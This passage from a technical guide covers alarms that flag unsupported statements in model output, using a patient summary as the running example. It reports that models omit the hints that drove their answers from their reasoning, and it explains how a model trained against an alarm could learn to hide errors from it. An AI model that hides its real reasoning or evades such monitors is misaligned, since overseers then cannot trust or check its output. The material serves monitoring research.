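| Both texts | 32.4% |
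| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |

A monitor that reads only the final answer would therefore miss most of the mentions. A hospital that buys a model through an interface without thinking text could use only this kind of monitor.

The size of the gap is less certain. The keywords include general words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily occur in thousands of words of thinking without referring to the hint. The answers are much shorter, and the prompt asked the model to select a single option, so many answers had little room for an explanation. Young proposes that rewarding only the final answer during training may teach models to leave hints out of that answer, but neither study tests this explanation.

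Reasoning can also mention a hint without stating that the answer relied on it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of cases, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. A different procedure, which used keywords first and a panel of three other models for unclear cases, gave 82.6%. The two disagreed most about the professor hint, at 53.9% and 97.3%. Young therefore warns against treating such percentages as absolute measurements.

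### From planted hints to ordinary reasoning

Hint experiments are useful because researchers know what changed the answer. In ordinary use this is unknown, so nobody can say for certain whether the reasoning left it out. Hint experiments are good evidence that models sometimes omit a decisive influence, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens without a planted hint.

One reason is that they count only the cases where the hint changed the answer. In Young's experiments, the average share of answers that switched to the hinted option ranged from 20% to 45% across models. Ivanova and colleagues' entropy result suggests that the model was unsure more often on these questions than on others. The share of omissions may therefore differ on questions that the model answers confidently.

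The rates also depend heavily on the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 79.4% of cases when it came from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% overall, while an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found 39% for the same model with the same six types of hint. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. He also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, which found that DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Ordinary prompts contain no standard hint, so it isn't obvious which of these rates would apply to them.

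A hint also gives the model a way to answer without doing the reasoning. A hard calculation may offer no such shortcut, so the model would have to rely on its written steps. The better results for adding mistakes in algebra fit this view, although they depend on labels made by reading the text. But reasoning without a hint isn't always faithful. Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts too, and distinguished it from the kind that hints produce.

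Detectors are even harder to transfer than rates. In Ivanova and colleagues' tests, most methods lost much of their performance when moved from one task to another, even though both tasks contained a user's opinion and differed only in subject. Good results on reasoning with planted hints therefore give little reason to expect a detector to work on reasoning without them.

The findings apply most directly to ordinary prompts that contain something like a hint, such as a diagnosis proposed in a referral letter or an opinion stated by the user. An operator can run a similar experiment on real inputs there. For Mr Lee's tablets, this would mean changing the number on the old order form, asking the question again, and checking whether the answer changes to match the form while the reasoning still doesn't mention it.

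## Acting on an alarm and keeping it reliable

The best response to an alarm depends on why the flagged sentence is unsupported, which the alarm rarely indicates.

### Six responses to an alarm

| Response | Added delay | What it can repair | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve evidence | A search, then rewriting the sentence | Missing information | The search finds nothing relevant, or finds text that makes the error look plausible |
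| Resample | Rewriting the sentence at least once | Guesses that change from sample to sample | The model repeats a confident error |
| Run a stronger verifier | One run per flagged sentence, possibly while the model writes the next | Nothing by itself, but it can dismiss false alarms | It shares the model's misconceptions or rejects a sound inference |
| Abstain | Almost none | Removes the unsupported statement | It also withholds correct statements |
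| Mark the sentence for a reader | None for the model, but it takes the reader's time | Anything the reader is able to check | Readers ignore marks that are usually wrong, or trust every unmarked sentence |
| Stop | None | Prevents further errors and saves computation | The alarm comes too late, or cuts off a sound response |

For "He has no known drug allergies", a search of the clinic's other files might find an allergy entry and settle the question. Resampling would probably produce the same phrase again. A verifier should reject the sentence, and the system could then leave it out with little harm to the summary. Abstaining does more harm when the user has asked a single question. In the audit of Apple's model, withholding answers when the samples disagreed left only 28% of the questions answered.

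Stopping generation works best when the rest of the response would be worthless, as in a repetition loop. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer and colleagues tested alarms on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, with a separate model scoring each step. When their simple threshold alarms caught a wrong solution, they did so about halfway through on average. Stopping there would save roughly half the computation for those solutions but leave the user without an answer.

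### Searching when the model is uncertain

FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, made retrieval depend on surprise. The model drafts its next sentence, and if any token's probability falls below a threshold, the system uses the draft as a search query. It can leave the improbable words out of the query so that a wrong guess doesn't distort the search. The model then rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its context.

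DRAGIN, from Su and colleagues in 2024, refined both the decision to search and the search query. Its trigger ignores function words and multiplies each remaining token's entropy by the attention it receives from later tokens. An uncertain word is therefore less likely to start a search if nothing later depends on it. DRAGIN builds the query from the words the model attended to most across the whole context, instead of using only the latest sentence.

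Both methods search only when the model is uncertain, so a confident stock phrase would not trigger a search. A groundedness trigger could start one, but the search still has to find the right kind of evidence. A medical guideline might say that doctors often prescribe apixaban for atrial fibrillation. That would make sentence 1 of Mr Lee's summary look better supported without showing why he takes the drug. His referral letter might give the reason.

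### When a correction does more harm than good

An accurate alarm can still make a system worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied agents, language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. A small "critic" model predicted whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks held out from training. If the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to its context.

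The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without the critic, followed by the range across four versions of the intervention.

| Agent | HotPotQA (questions that combine facts) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 49.7–54.7 | 5.8 → 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 66.7–70.3 | 14.7 → 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 34.7–38.5 | 16.1 → 15.3–16.6 |

Intervening never helped on HotPotQA, and MiniMax lost more than 25 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent would fail by itself, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

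$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a trial with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time. Intervention turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. At those rates, intervening helps only when the failure rate is above 82%. The predicted gain in success rate was about 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 that the best intervention achieved in the trial. On all 202 tasks, the largest gain was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before deployment, mainly to find out when not to intervene.

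The same calculation applies to rewriting flagged sentences. The detector in the earlier precision example flagged about 172 of every 1,000 sentences, and 30 of those flags were correct. Suppose automatic rewriting repairs half of the 30 unsupported sentences but introduces an error into 10% of the 142 supported ones. It would then repair 15 sentences and add errors to about 14, so the text would hardly be better.

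Checking a flag before changing anything avoids much of this damage. A system can also write an alternative and keep the original unless a verifier rates the new version higher. This resembles choosing among finished attempts, which Vasudev and colleagues suggest doing instead when interruptions spoil more outputs than they rescue.

### A cascade worked through

A cascade runs a signal that needs little compute on all the output and a stronger verifier only on the parts the signal flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, and the signal flags 200, including 30 of the unsupported ones. The verifier catches 90% of the unsupported sentences it checks and wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones.

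| | Verify every sentence | Verify flagged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences verified | 1,000 | 200 |
| Unsupported sentences removed | 45 | 27 |
| Unsupported sentences left in the output | 5 | 23 |
| Supported sentences wrongly rejected | 95 | 17 |

The cascade cuts the verifier's work by 80% and rejects far fewer sound sentences, but it leaves more than four times as many errors. The verifier checked and missed only three of the 23 remaining errors. The other 20 never reached it, so even a perfect verifier would leave them in the output.

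The total saving depends on how much compute the first signal needs. With Bouke's estimates for a small scorer and a 14-billion-parameter judge, the cascade needs 429 + 0.2 × 20,376, or about 4,500 GFLOPs per sentence, which is 78% less than judging every sentence. With MiniCheck as the verifier, the cascade only reduces compute from 717 to 572 GFLOPs per sentence, and it's hard to justify missing 20 errors for a 20% saving. A surprise signal would save more, because it needs almost no extra compute if the system already has the model's probabilities.

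But a signal that needs no extra computation may let too many errors through. Schirmer and colleagues compared the verifier's score for each step of Mistral 7B's solutions with the lowest token log-probability in that step. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30%, the verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions and the log-probabilities caught about half. A cascade that used those log-probabilities as its first stage could therefore catch no more than about half the errors, however good its second stage was.

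Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sentences gives an estimate of how many errors the first stage misses. In the example, 20 of the 800 unflagged sentences are unsupported, so a reviewer who checks 200 of them should find about five. A reviewer who checks only flagged sentences would find none of these errors.

### Grounded, ungrounded or unsure

Kersting and colleagues add a third verdict to their comparison of text with federal regulations. Their method represents each sentence as a vector and calculates the step $D$ from one sentence to the next. It then finds similar places in the regulations and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the steps there. The score is the average deviation over the $k$ largest components of the difference between $D$ and $\mu$, with $k$ set to 50:

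$$\zeta = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_k}{k}, \qquad z_i = \frac{|D_i - \mu_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

A score below the lower of two thresholds means "grounded", one above the upper threshold means "ungrounded", and anything in between means "unsure". Moving the thresholds apart usually reduces errors but lowers coverage, the share of cases that get a definite verdict.

In the first test, a language model reworded pairs of neighbouring sentences, keeping or changing their meaning. With thresholds of 1.0 and 3.75, coverage was about 50%, and the definite verdicts were as follows.

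| | Verdict: grounded | Verdict: ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | 3,974 | 316 |
| Meaning changed | 152 | 10,479 |

About 4% of the "grounded" verdicts and 3% of the "ungrounded" ones were wrong, and F1 was 0.978. However, Kersting and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same examples, some of which were easy, such as an altered regulation that referred to "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances". The test set had roughly equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful pairs, so about 70% of the faithful ones must have been labelled "unsure". A simpler method that used only the nearest matching step in the regulations had an F1 of 0.980.

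The second test used answers that a language model had written without seeing the regulations. At 50% coverage, precision was 92%, recall was 78% and F1 was 84%, while a plain comparison of sentence vectors reached about 86%. These figures are less impressive than they look because 714 of the 829 answers in the test were unsupported or contradicted, so labelling every answer "ungrounded" would give an F1 of about 93% on the full set.

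An "unsure" verdict still requires a response. If a verifier handles those cases, it checks half of the output at 50% coverage, compared with a fifth in the cascade above. The method also measures how typical a step is of the reference texts. If those texts were clinical notes, "He has no known drug allergies" would probably count as grounded because so many notes contain it.

### Which hosted models return probabilities

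A surprise signal needs token probabilities, which several of the newest hosted models no longer return. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's Vertex AI platform would give developers the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had stopped working overnight. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* (J_Kvt) asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and the reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

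Even when Gemini's probabilities are available, they may come too late to act on during generation. The documentation for Pydantic's AI library lists them as available only for Vertex AI requests that don't stream the text as the model writes it.

Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities depends mainly on whether they reason before answering. Microsoft, which also hosts these models, lists log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned the probability of each chosen token. The original request had reasoning switched off. Asking for two or more alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1 but caused errors on the later models, although one user reported that GPT-5.4 later returned 20. Another user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* received no probabilities when the answer had to follow a fixed data format.

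OpenAI still lets developers turn reasoning off in GPT-5.6. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the lowest reasoning setting, so if OpenAI still withholds token probabilities when a model uses reasoning, Astra never returns them. This restriction also prevents anyone using these models through OpenAI's interface from measuring the entropy of individual reasoning steps. Much of this evidence comes from users' tests, and the results could change without notice, so operators should test the exact model and settings they plan to use.

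The probability of the chosen token is enough to calculate surprisal and perplexity, but entropy, margin and first-token confidence also require the probabilities of alternative tokens. Without any probabilities from the original model, an operator can still compare repeated answers, run a verifier, or use an open model to calculate surprisal and the context gap.

### After a model update

*Alignment is not free* (2025), a post by the company Variance, describes a confidence signal that stopped working when the company upgraded its model. In an online discussion, its author suggested that post-training might have damaged the new model's calibration, but called this "a hunch" and wondered whether others could reproduce the effect. This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it shows why an operator shouldn't assume that a signal will still work after an upgrade.

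Probes have a similar problem, because an update can change the activations they read. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, with two and seven billion parameters, and kept the probes fixed while the models went through up to 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory; LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights; and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

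| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A small change in AUROC could also accompany a larger loss in detection at a strict threshold. For probes that detected harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

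Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still there but in a different form. In a targeted test, Duan also realigned the activations without new labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. None of the probes was trained to detect unsupported statements, so these rates may not apply to groundedness. Still, fine-tuning is a good reason to test a probe again before relying on it.

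One advantage of using a separate open model to calculate the context gap is that the scorer stays the same when a hospital's supplier upgrades the model that writes summaries. The new model may still write differently, which can shift the scores, so the threshold needs checking.

### New tasks and settings

An alarm can also become unreliable when the tasks change, even if the model doesn't. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in text it read. Gao set thresholds on 100 cases to keep false alarms within 10%, then applied them to 75 cases from different tasks. The main activation probe produced false alarms in 18.7% of these, and a version that also used the visible text did so in 20.0%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or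 more would have been about 0.2%.

Another of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 but missed all 38 cases with a harmful action when false alarms were limited to 5%. For a hospital, the equivalent of new tasks might be summaries from a different department, where records have a different format and different phrases are routine.

A new temperature setting also calls for a new threshold, but operators of hosted models may not know which settings apply. One participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* couldn't tell whether newer GPT-5 models use a requested temperature or ignore it.

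False alarms add up over retries, as they do over tokens. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% per task over ten independent attempts, and could be anywhere from 5% to 50% if the attempts are related.

### Setting the threshold again

After any of these changes, an operator should set the threshold again using new output. Gao gives the minimum number of independent sound examples, $m$, needed to keep the false-alarm rate within $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

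$$m \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

When the threshold is the highest score among the $m$ examples, the true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if none of them came from the highest-scoring 5% of sound output. The probability of that is $0.95^m$, which drops below 5% at 59 examples. Limiting the rate to 1% with the same confidence would take 299 examples. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 suitable examples, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. A dashboard that reported this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

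Schirmer and colleagues also test a weaker guarantee, which keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over many sets of examples. For a 5% budget, this needs only 19 sound examples, but the false-alarm rate with a threshold set from any particular set could still exceed the budget. Both guarantees assume that future output resembles the examples, and neither ensures that the alarm catches many errors. Checking how many it catches requires fresh unsupported examples as well.

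A change in the overall alarm rate can hint early at trouble, without labels. If a monitor flagged 20% of sentences before a model upgrade and flags 5% after it, the new model may be making fewer unsupported statements, or the signal may have stopped responding to them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sentences can distinguish the two.

### Training against the alarm

An alarm can also stop being useful if a developer rewards a model for not triggering it. The model can earn that reward by making fewer unsupported statements, or by making them in ways the signal doesn't detect.

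A model rewarded for avoiding a surprise alarm could learn to state its inventions more confidently or to use more stock phrases. If the alarm uses the context gap, the model could learn to connect unsupported claims to details from the source. For example, "Because he started apixaban on 3 March, the patient has atrial fibrillation" would probably have a large gap, because it contains words that are much more probable with Mr Lee's record than without it. Training against a probe could shift the activations it reads. Duan found that fine-tuning often shifts them even without such a reward.

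Choosing prompts by their alarm rate can have the same effect without any training. If a team compares 20 prompts and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms, it may have chosen the prompt whose errors are hardest for the signal to detect. To guard against this, the team can have people check a random sample of the output and keep their labels out of both training and prompt selection. If the alarm rate falls but these reviewers find as many errors as before, the change has only made errors less likely to trigger the alarm.
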